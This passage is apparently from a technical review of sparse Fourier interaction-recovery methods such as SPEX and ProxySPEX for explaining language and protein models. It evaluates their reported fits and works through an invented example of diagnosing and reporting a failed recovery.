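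The query budgets explain much of SPEX's poor performance. For a HotpotQA input with 64 to 128 sentences, the largest budget is between 3,072 and 7,168 queries. With its usual settings, SPEX would have to lower b from 8 to 4 or 5, which leaves 16 or 32 bins per matrix. Peeling then stalls at about 39 or 78 coefficients of equal size, respectively. By comparison, SPEX recovered an average of 73 coefficients on such inputs with b = 8.

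The query budget cannot be the whole explanation, because the DROP passages and the reviews in this comparison both have 256 to 512 words and get the same number of queries. When Butler and colleagues removed the features that each surrogate rated most influential, SPEX beat LASSO on the reviews but not on DROP. With its full budget, SPEX had also barely beaten the linear fit on DROP passages of this length.

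Kang and colleagues are more positive about small budgets, reporting that SPEX often beats linear models even at b = 4. The two papers use different linear baselines, which may explain the disagreement. With 2,208 queries and 400 words, an ordinary or ridge regression has only five or six queries per coefficient, and LASSO usually performs better with so few.

### Attention heads and training images

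Butler and colleagues also studied attention heads but reported no R² for that study. They took the first three, middle three and last three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions.

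Pruning with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than pruning with LASSO or picking the best of 5,000 random subsets in every setting tested. This is good evidence that the interactions help in choosing heads. But the test set has only 111 questions, which gives a standard error of almost five percentage points at 60% accuracy, and every comparison uses the same questions. Finding one good subset is also a different task from predicting accuracy on all subsets.

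The paper also divides the surrogate's spectral energy among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers, and reports that within-layer interactions grow in the later layers. Without an R², readers can't tell whether the surrogate explains 90% of the variance in the model's accuracy or 30%.

Some of the within-layer energy may come from how they switched heads off. After setting a head's output to zero, they scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, so removing one head changes the effect of all the others. They did this at every depth, so it does not by itself explain the growth in later layers.

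A second case study treats the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, as features. It uses 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images. That is only 0.38 times n log₂ n, about a fifth of the smallest multiple used in the language tests. Butler and colleagues again report no R², but many of the image pairs that ProxySPEX identifies as redundant look very similar. This is some independent evidence that those interactions are real.

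### Protein models

An older study of proteins provides an exact transform for comparison. In *On Recovering Higher-Order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024) analysed ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Their features were usually ten positions in a protein. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, which gives about 10 trillion sequences. They also studied a reduced version in which each position either keeps its original amino acid or takes one fixed replacement, which leaves 1,024 sequences, few enough to query them all.

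The sparse recovery algorithm q-SFT was run on the 20-letter version of two sets of positions in the protein domain GB1, using 7.04 million sequences. On 10,000 random test sequences, R² was 0.72 for one set and 0.66 for the other. Single positions accounted for 99.2% and 92.2% of the recovered energy and pairs for the rest, with no terms recovered above order 2. In the exact transforms of the reduced versions, however, terms of order 3 and above accounted for 3% and 10% of the variance.

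These percentages probably understate how much high-order energy the recovery missed, because the two-letter version is a different function from the 20-letter one. If the two amino acids at each position are a random pair, a third-order term in the 20-letter function keeps on average only (10/19)³, or 15%, of its energy at order 3 in the two-letter version, and most of the rest moves to orders 1 and 2. A first-order term keeps 53% at order 1. The true shares at order 3 and above could therefore be well over 3% and 10%, and could even be the entire 28% and 34% that q-SFT failed to explain.

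An ordinary regression on the first- and second-order terms could have measured how much of the variance lies at those orders (its R²) and how much lies above them (the remainder). Ten positions with 20 amino acids each have 190 first-order coefficients and 16,245 second-order ones, and 7 million queries are plenty to estimate them all. The paper reports no such fit. Its explanation is that q-SFT misses high-order coefficients because they have less energy.

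In the same study, the results depended on the choice of output. Using a different published formula for the ESM2 score lowered the average order from 1.6 to 1.1 and the fraction of coefficients above the study's threshold from 0.4 to 0.1.

Other papers cite Tsui and Aghazadeh's study for more than it found. With the main scoring formula, about half of the coefficients up to order 5 were above the threshold for two of the three proteins, yet Kang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a small number of interactions often drive a language model's output. In GB1, the only interactions that the sparse recovery found were pairs, which Tsui and Aghazadeh count as higher-order. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), a newer study of ESM-2, credits their study with recovering higher-order interactions in GB1 by sparse Fourier analysis.

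Later work from the same group shows a similar gap between theory and trained models. *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) tests an improved algorithm on artificial functions with 1,000 non-zero coefficients, and its squared error falls below 1% of the average squared output. The lowest error is 37% on a small network that predicts heart disease and 42% on one that predicts protein fluorescence. Because the average squared output is never smaller than the variance, R² is at most 0.63 for the heart disease network and 0.58 for the protein network.

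### Noise, missed terms or high orders

None of these studies reports repeated queries of the same input, but noise is unlikely to explain much of the missing variance. The outputs are mostly logits or probabilities of a fixed answer, which barely change between runs on the same hardware. This is clearest for the heart-disease network, which is a fixed function with only 4.5 million possible inputs. Its 37% error therefore consists entirely of missing or wrong coefficients.

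Noise could matter more for commercial models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) computed feature attributions for GPT-4o twice and found a correlation of 0.953 between the runs. If the model's outputs are about as repeatable, the noise ceiling would be around 0.95, far above most of the scores in the table.

More queries seem able to recover much of the missing variance for movie reviews. SPEX reached an R² of 0.76 on reviews of 256 to 511 words with b = 8. When Butler and colleagues studied hierarchy in reviews of about the same length, they ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. If the two sets of reviews are comparable, a larger recovery could explain more than half of the missing 24%.

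Short inputs also give some information about order. Kang and colleagues fitted regressions with every term up to order 2, 3 or 4 when there were few enough features. With 15 features there are 1,941 terms up to order 4 and 21,504 queries, so the fits should be close to exact. Each fit's R² is then the share of energy up to that order, and subtracting one from the next gives the share at each order:

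| Input | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% | about 0% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 25% | 14% | 7% | 16% |

The reviews fit the theory of sparse, low-order spectra, but HotpotQA does not, even though its output is a log-probability. SPEX reaches 0.87 on these short HotpotQA inputs, slightly above the 0.84 for orders 1 to 4, so it must have found some terms of order 5. A lack of data cannot explain the remaining 13% of the variance, because SPEX had queried a large share of the possible masks, and nearly all of them for inputs of up to 11 sentences. Terms above the decoder's order limit are a plausible cause.

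On HotpotQA inputs with 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX also missed low-order structure. The regression up to order 3 explained 72% of the variance, and SPEX explained 67%. At most 28% of the variance can therefore lie above order 3, which is less than the 33% SPEX left unexplained. Unless SPEX added false high-order terms, at least five percentage points of its error came from orders 1 to 3. With 32 to 63 sentences, even a regression on pairs explained slightly more of the variance than SPEX, 59% against 57%.

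For inputs of hundreds of words, the published results don't show whether the unexplained variance comes from dozens of moderately sized coefficients that were missed or from a huge number of tiny ones. With the total variance scaled to 1, a tail holding 29% of the variance on the longest reviews would produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.034 in each bin. A coefficient would then need to be about 0.07 to pass SPEX's fit check. The whole 29% could come from sixty missed coefficients just below that size or from a billion tiny ones.

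### What a few terms explain

SPEX still beats the linear fit in every row of the table, often with a shorter formula. On reviews of more than 1,000 words, its 82 terms explain 71% of the variance, while a linear fit with over 1,000 terms explains 59%. Butler and colleagues' finding that about 200 terms are enough also supports short lists of terms, although they compared them with longer lists from the same trees, not with the model.

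The largest recovered terms also agree with human judgments. In HotpotQA, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues compared these labels with the ten strongest interactions from each method, and SPEX matched them better than third-order regressions did at every query budget. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* objects that the labels are a flat set, so they cannot confirm that the model combines the facts in the way an interaction implies. The agreement still makes it unlikely that the strongest interactions are artifacts of aliasing.

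In their study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that AND and OR interactions can predict a language model's output on all 2^n masks. This is possible for any function if every interaction is included, so the proof is not evidence that a small number of interactions is enough.

### The models tested

Most of the evidence comes from small models. DistilBERT dates from 2019 and has about 66 million parameters, and the image-captioning tests use a 2021 version of CLIP. The question-answering results in SPEX come from a three-billion-parameter model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. ProxySPEX lists eight-billion-parameter Llama models for the same tasks in its main text but the three-billion-parameter model in its appendix, so it is unclear which model produced its results on them.

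Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to larger models, the most capable in their paper. They explained a wrong answer by GPT-4o mini and an image description by the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, but gave no R² for either, so the fit of those surrogates is unknown.

The 2026 benchmark by Thies and colleagues is much broader, but its only language model is again DistilBERT. Its main score is the error in the interactions, and it computes exact values by querying every mask only when there are at most 25 features. The newer language models tested for sparsity, such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, had at most ten words masked. No one has measured how well a few hundred Fourier terms describe a current large model on a full page of text. The fit could be better or worse for a larger model, since it may fill in masked words more reliably but may also draw on more combinations of them.

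## Finding the cause of a failed recovery and choosing a response

When a surrogate explains little more than half of the variance, the right response may be more queries, a higher order limit, a different output or a different set of masks, depending on what the recovery missed. An invented example with known components shows how to identify what was missed and what each response requires.

### A surrogate with an R² of 0.55

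Suppose an input has 64 words and the measured output has a variance of 1 on uniform masks, divided like this:

| Part of the output | Variance | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.40 | 20 coefficients of size 0.141 |
| Pairs | 0.15 | 10 coefficients of size 0.122 |
| One parity over nine words | 0.15 | 1 coefficient of size 0.387 |
| Diffuse tail near order 32 | 0.20 | about 10^18 tiny coefficients |
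| Query noise | 0.10 | different on every query |

A researcher runs SPEX with b = 8 and t = 5, which takes 27,648 queries. The tail and the noise cause interference with a standard deviation of √(0.30/256), or 0.034, so coefficients above about 0.07 usually pass the fit check. SPEX finds all 20 words and all 10 pairs. It cannot return the nine-word parity, which has the largest coefficient in the spectrum, because a term's order plus the number of wrong signs must not exceed t.

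On held-out masks, the surrogate scores 0.55 and a linear fit scores 0.40. The noise ceiling, estimated from repeated queries, is 0.90. The gap of 0.35 between the surrogate and the ceiling is variance lost to missing or wrong coefficients, but the researcher can't tell from these scores which coefficients are responsible.

Pairs of correlated masks, in which the second mask copies each bit of the first with probability ρ, give the rough order of the missing terms:

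| ρ | Covariance of the outputs | Surrogate's prediction | Gap | Gap if all the missing energy were in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Missing pairwise interactions would leave a wide gap at both values of ρ. The gap almost closes at ρ = 0.8, so most of the missing energy must be at high orders. With 1,000 pairs of masks, the covariance of the outputs has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to measure a gap of 0.02. The covariance of the surrogate's errors estimates the same gap with a standard error of about 0.015, so it is the better choice.

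The tail and the noise leave about 0.0012 of leftover energy in each of SPEX's bins, but one bin under each matrix holds 0.15, about 130 times as much. A single coefficient therefore accounts for 0.15 of the missing energy, and the other 0.20 is spread evenly. The diagnosis takes 3,200 queries (1,000 test masks, 200 repeats and 2,000 partner masks), 12% as many as the recovery.

### Causes and responses

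| Cause | Evidence | Response | Cost with 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query noise | Repeats of the same mask disagree, so the ceiling is low | Use a less noisy output, then more queries | Twice the queries for half the noise variance |
| Too few bins | Missing energy at low orders | Raise b | Four times the queries for every 2 added to b |
| Very many low-order terms | Missing energy at low orders, spread evenly over the bins | Regression on every term up to order 2 | About 27,000 random masks |
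| Order above the limit | Missing energy at high orders, concentrated in a few bins | Raise t, or solve for the set from stored outputs | 43,776 queries for t = 9, or none |
| Curved output scale | Outputs bend away from the linear fit | Transform the output | None if the raw outputs are stored |
| Diffuse tail | Missing energy at high orders, spread evenly over the bins | Group or fix features, or mask less | A new recovery |

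Several causes can occur together, as they do in the example. It makes sense to start with those that need no new queries.

### Noise and the number of bins

Removing noise at its source takes the fewest queries. If the score is whether one sampled answer is correct, and the model is right half of the time on a given mask, sampling alone adds a variance of 0.25. Using the model's probability of the correct answer as the score instead removes nearly all of that variance without extra queries.

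When the noise remains, new masks usually help more than repeats. In the example, querying every mask twice takes 55,296 queries and lowers the interference from 0.034 to 0.031. Setting b = 9 takes the same number of queries and lowers it to 0.024. Repeats are better only when there are so few features that the recovery has already used nearly every mask.

The query counts below come from Kang and colleagues and apply to inputs of 37 to 92 features. The last row extends their formula.

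| b | Queries | Interference in the example | Smallest coefficient likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,728 | 0.137 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 6,912 | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 27,648 | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 110,592 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

With b = 4, SPEX would find almost none of the words or pairs. With b = 6, the single words would be right at the threshold and most pairs below it. A researcher who saw a low R² at either setting should raise b. Going from b = 8 to b = 10 would quadruple the number of queries, but the extra bins would find nothing more and R² would stay at 0.55. It is therefore worth locating the missing energy before running more queries.

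Adding bins is also a poor response when the missing energy is at low orders but spread over very many terms. If the 0.15 in pairs were divided equally among all 2,016 possible pairs, each coefficient would be 0.009, and SPEX would miss them even at b = 10. Ordinary least squares does better here. With 27,648 random masks and 2,081 terms up to order 2, its expected R² is about 0.51 however the energy is divided among the pairs, compared with 0.40 for a surrogate with only single words. Kang and colleagues suggest that a refined SPEX would first use the number of features and the maximum order to determine whether to fit such a regression instead.

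### Raising the order limit

The cost of a higher order limit depends on which error-correcting codes exist. Han, in *BCH Codes*, tabulates them. At length 127, the code that corrects five errors has room for 92 features and needs 35 shifts, while the one that corrects nine has room for 71 features and needs 56 shifts. For 64 features and b = 8, this gives:

| t | Shifts | Queries |
|---|---|---|
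| 5 | 35 | 27,648 |
| 6 | 42 | 33,024 |
| 7 | 49 | 38,400 |
| 9 | 56 | 43,776 |
| 10 | 63 | 49,152 |
| 11 | 84 | 65,280 |

No separate code exists for t = 8, so it needs as many samples as t = 9. The number jumps at t = 11 because the code of length 127 has room for only 57 features, so a code of length 255 is needed.

With t = 9, the decoder can return the nine-word parity only if all 56 signs are right. They almost certainly are here, because the coefficient is 11 times the interference. R² rises from 0.55 to 0.70 with 58% more queries. For a nine-word term of size 0.07, about one sign in 50 would be wrong, and the decoder would fail on most bins.

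The stored outputs may be enough to identify the parity. The 35 signs in its bin give 35 linear equations modulo 2 for the unknown set k. The indices of the three overfull bins, one from each matrix, give 24 more. If these 59 equations are independent, they leave five of the 64 bits undetermined, so k must be one of 32 sets. The product of the surrogate's error and a set's parity, averaged over the 1,000 held-out masks, should be 0.387 for the right set and roughly zero for the other 31, with a standard error of 0.02.

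Published SPEX does not include this step, but it is easy to program and needs new queries only to compute a final R². It works when a large term stands out clearly in its bins. It takes more computation as features are added, because each added feature doubles the number of candidates, which reaches 8.6 billion at 92 features.

### Why no setting recovers the diffuse tail

After this repair, the surrogate scores 0.70, and the ceiling is 0.90. The remaining gap of 0.20 comes from the diffuse tail, which no choice of b or t will recover.

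The reason is a matter of counting. Suppose a tail of energy E consists of T coefficients, each drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Before any queries, each coefficient has an expected energy of E/T. A query gives one linear equation, which fixes one combination of the coefficients and reduces the expected unexplained energy by at most E/T. After N queries, the expected share of the tail that any method can explain is therefore at most

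N/T

The bound covers every decoder, including one that picks each mask after seeing the previous outputs.

A 64-word input has 1.8 × 10^18 sets of 32 words. If the tail is spread over all of them, 27,648 queries can explain at most 1.5 × 10^−14 of it. Explaining half would take about 9 × 10^17 queries, or 29 million years at a thousand queries per second. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AND interactions: for an arbitrary function, no method does better than querying all 2^n masks. The paper adds that this is equally true of Shapley values. That holds for exact values, but random sampling can still estimate a Shapley value well because it is a single average, not a full description of the function.

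The bound assumes that the tail has no pattern. The 1,024 coefficients of a ten-word AND look like a dense spectrum, but the ten words and the strength of the AND determine all of them. A researcher who can guess the rule behind a tail may be able to describe it with a few numbers. Otherwise, the researcher can only measure something else or ask about a smaller set of masks.

### Changing the output

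The easiest rule to check for is a curved scale. Evidence that it matters comes from genetics, where researchers use the same transform with mutations in place of words. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations whose effects simply add up to a value P. They then passed P through a saturating curve,

(1 + K)P / (1 + KP), with K = 2

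and computed the coefficients of the result. The analysis found interactions up to order 4, including one among four particular mutations, although the simulation contained none.

To correct for a curved scale, Sailer and Harms first plot each observed value against the sum of the average single-mutation effects. A curved scale makes the points follow a smooth curve, while real interactions scatter them around it. They fit a curve to the points, use it to remove the curvature from the data, and compute the coefficients again. In a simulation with both a curved scale and real interactions, this raised the R² between recovered and true coefficients from 0.242 to 0.928.

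The same check on a language model needs no new queries if the raw outputs are stored. The researcher plots the outputs against the linear fit and, if the points follow a curve, switches to a scale that straightens it, such as log-odds instead of probabilities. Straightening a curve also changes the noise. At the top of the curve above, where the slope is 1/3, the noise triples.

Real interactions often remain even on a better scale. Sailer and Harms analysed seven experimental data sets and found a curved scale in five. After correcting for it, they still found significant high-order interactions in all seven, which accounted for 2.2% to 31% of the variation.

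A smooth curve is also unlikely to have caused the tail in the 64-word example, because curving an additive score puts most of the new energy at low orders, not near order 32. Energy centred on half the number of features suggests that the output jumps unpredictably between similar masks. This might happen if the model responds erratically to garbled text, in which case the masks need to change.

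### Changing the features or the masks

Grouping the 64 words into 16 four-word phrases reduces the number of possible masks to 65,536, few enough to query them all and compute the exact transform. This takes about 2.4 times as many queries as the original SPEX run. The spectrum may still be dense, but the transform gives every coefficient, and noise gives each one a standard error of only 0.001. With 12 groups, the exact transform takes 4,096 queries.

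The drawback is that grouping adds coefficients together. A parity over words becomes a parity over the groups that contain an odd number of those words. The nine-word parity stays at order 9 if its words are in nine different groups, but drops to order 7 if two of them share a group, because their signs cancel. Grouping also hides the separate effects of words within a phrase.

Another option is to keep 48 of the words and mask only the other 16, chosen for example by their single-word effects in the first run. This again leaves 65,536 masks, but each keeps at least 75% of the text, and the average is 87.5%. The coefficients then describe the effects of the 16 words when the other 48 are present, which many readers will find more useful than their effects in a text with half its words missing.

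A researcher who wants to keep all 64 words in play can remove fewer at a time, for example by keeping each with probability 0.9. SPEX cannot use such masks, because sums of its random rows remove about half of the features. A regression can, but parities are no longer uncorrelated on these masks. The natural replacement for each feature is

(mᵢ − 0.9)/0.3

where mᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps word i and 0 if it removes it. These variables and their products are uncorrelated when words are kept independently with probability 0.9, so squared coefficients again add up to the variance on such masks. High-order interactions become hard to measure, since a mask removes all five words of a given set only once in 100,000 queries.

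Before running a full recovery, it is worth testing whether milder masking reduces the tail. A linear fit to 1,000 masks at the 90% level, scored on another 1,000 with 200 repeats, is enough for a first answer. If this fit comes much closer to its noise ceiling than the linear fit on uniform masks did, the tail probably came from garbled text. Otherwise, the model depends on its input in a complicated way even when most of the text is present.

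### What missing terms do to other measures

A researcher may have to stop at an R² of 0.55 or 0.70. Whether the recovered coefficients can still support a claim depends on the measure the researcher converts them into. As in the earlier example of a five-word AND, a Banzhaf interaction, (−2)^|S| F(S), needs only its own coefficient, while an AND (Möbius) term, (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), also adds up the coefficients of every larger set. (Butler and colleagues print the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(S) in their conversion table, which is correct only for single features. For a pair it gives the wrong sign and half the size.)

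Shapley values inherit missing terms too. Kang and colleagues give the Shapley value of feature i as

−2 Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over all T of odd order that contain i

Suppose two words in the 64-word example, A and B, form one of the pairs, appear in no other pair, and both belong to the nine-word parity. The coefficients are F(A) = F(B) = −0.141 for the single words, F(A, B) = 0.122 for the pair, and 0.387 for the parity. The table compares the values from the original surrogate with those after adding the parity. The last column gives the typical further change from the diffuse tail, assuming its coefficients have random signs.

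| Measure | From the surrogate | With the parity | Typical change from the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value of A | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction of A and B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| AND term of A alone | 0.04 | −0.74 | 0.6 |
| AND term of A and B | 0.49 | 2.04 | 0.9 |
| AND term of all nine words | 0 | −198 | 7 |

One missing term makes the Shapley value too high by 0.09, or 44% of its correct value. The tail barely affects the Shapley value, because the formula divides each coefficient by its order. The AND terms are useless here. Even the sign of the term for A alone is wrong, and the tail by itself would change that term by more than the word's whole Banzhaf value.

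Recovering the parity does not fully correct the AND terms. An error of 0.005 in the parity's coefficient causes an error of 2.6 in the AND term over the same nine words.

The residual correction used in ProxySHAP can repair a Shapley value. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of this correction grows only with log n for single features, much more slowly than for interactions. Someone who needs AND-style terms can stop the sum at a chosen order, which gives the Faith-Banzhaf index. At order 2, its values in the example are 0.04 for A and 0.49 for the pair, and neither the parity nor the tail affects them. These values describe the best approximation to the model with terms up to order 2, not the model's complete AND terms.

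### Searching for AND terms directly

A few ANDs can produce a dense Fourier spectrum, so one alternative is to skip the Fourier transform and search for the AND terms directly. Kang and colleagues developed an algorithm for this in 2024 and proved that it tolerates noise. The later SPEX paper, by Kang and several of the same colleagues, reports that the algorithm fails in practice because the AND transform amplifies noise.

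The AND term over d features is a signed sum of 2^d outputs, so noise of variance σ² in each output gives the term a noise variance of 2^d σ². With b = 8, a bin of the AND algorithm combines up to 256 outputs, which raises the example's noise variance from 0.10 to as much as 25.6. A Fourier bin averages its 256 outputs instead, which reduces the variance to 0.0004.

The failure is consistent with the 2024 proof, which assumes that noise of equal variance is added to every bin after the transform and so leaves out the amplification. The paper says that large models will probably need more robustness to small non-zero interactions.

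Measuring a single low-order AND term does not require recovery. The term for A and B needs only four outputs, all with the other words masked: neither word present, only A, only B, and both. Repeating each query 100 times gives a standard error of 0.06 in the example. But these masks remove at least 62 of the 64 words, so the result reflects the model's behavior on an almost empty text.

### What to report

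A list of interactions is hard to judge without the conditions that produced it. For each explained input, or as a distribution over many inputs, a report should state:

- the features, the placeholder, the output score and how often the masks keep each feature
- the method, its version and its settings, including b, t, the fit threshold and the number of queries for SPEX, or the number of masks, the tree depths and the number of terms kept for ProxySPEX
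- held-out R² with its interval, beside the R² of a linear fit and the noise ceiling
- an estimate of the tail and the orders at which it lies
- the measure used for the interactions and the highest order that the method could have returned
- the surrogate's error on the intact input

For the 64-word example, the researcher could report that SPEX with b = 8 and t = 5 reached an R² of 0.55 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.59) on 1,000 uniform masks, compared with 0.40 for a linear fit and a ceiling of 0.90. The 30 recovered terms, which are 20 words and 10 pairs, explain 61% of the variance that is not noise. The other 39% is mostly at high orders, and the bins show at least one large coefficient that this run could not identify.

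The interactions themselves need translating. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* notes that researchers still find the Boolean interactions from SPEX hard to interpret. For a pair, four average outputs are clearer than a coefficient. With the numbers for A and B, and measured from the overall mean, they are:

| Words kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.16 |
| Only A | −0.12 |
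| Only B | −0.12 |
| Both | 0.41 |

The score rises noticeably only when both words are present, which is hard to see from a coefficient of 0.122. These averages depend on only four low-order coefficients, including the constant, so missing other terms does not bias them.

### When to give no list

Whether a list of terms is acceptable depends on the claim it has to support, so no single R² threshold works for every list. In the example, every term on the list is real at an R² of 0.55, while the surrogate that missed a ten-word AND had an R² of 0.94.

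A claim that a particular interaction exists requires only that its coefficient pass a test on fresh uniform masks, which it can do even when the tail is large. A claim that the model has no important interactions beyond those listed requires an R² close to the ceiling and evidence that the method could have found larger sets. The example supports only the first kind of claim.

In some situations a researcher should publish no interactions at all:

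- The surrogate predicts no better than the linear fit on the same test masks. The single-word effects may still be worth reporting, but the data give no support for the interactions as a group.
- R² is zero or negative, and the researcher has not found and fixed the cause.
- Most of the listed interactions fail when tested on fresh masks. The few that pass can be reported as individual findings, with the number tested.
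- The list is meant to explain the model's actual answer, but the surrogate is badly wrong on the intact input.

In these cases, the failed recovery is the useful result. Reporting it with its R², its ceiling and the orders where the missing energy lies lets others avoid running another 27,648 queries with the same settings.
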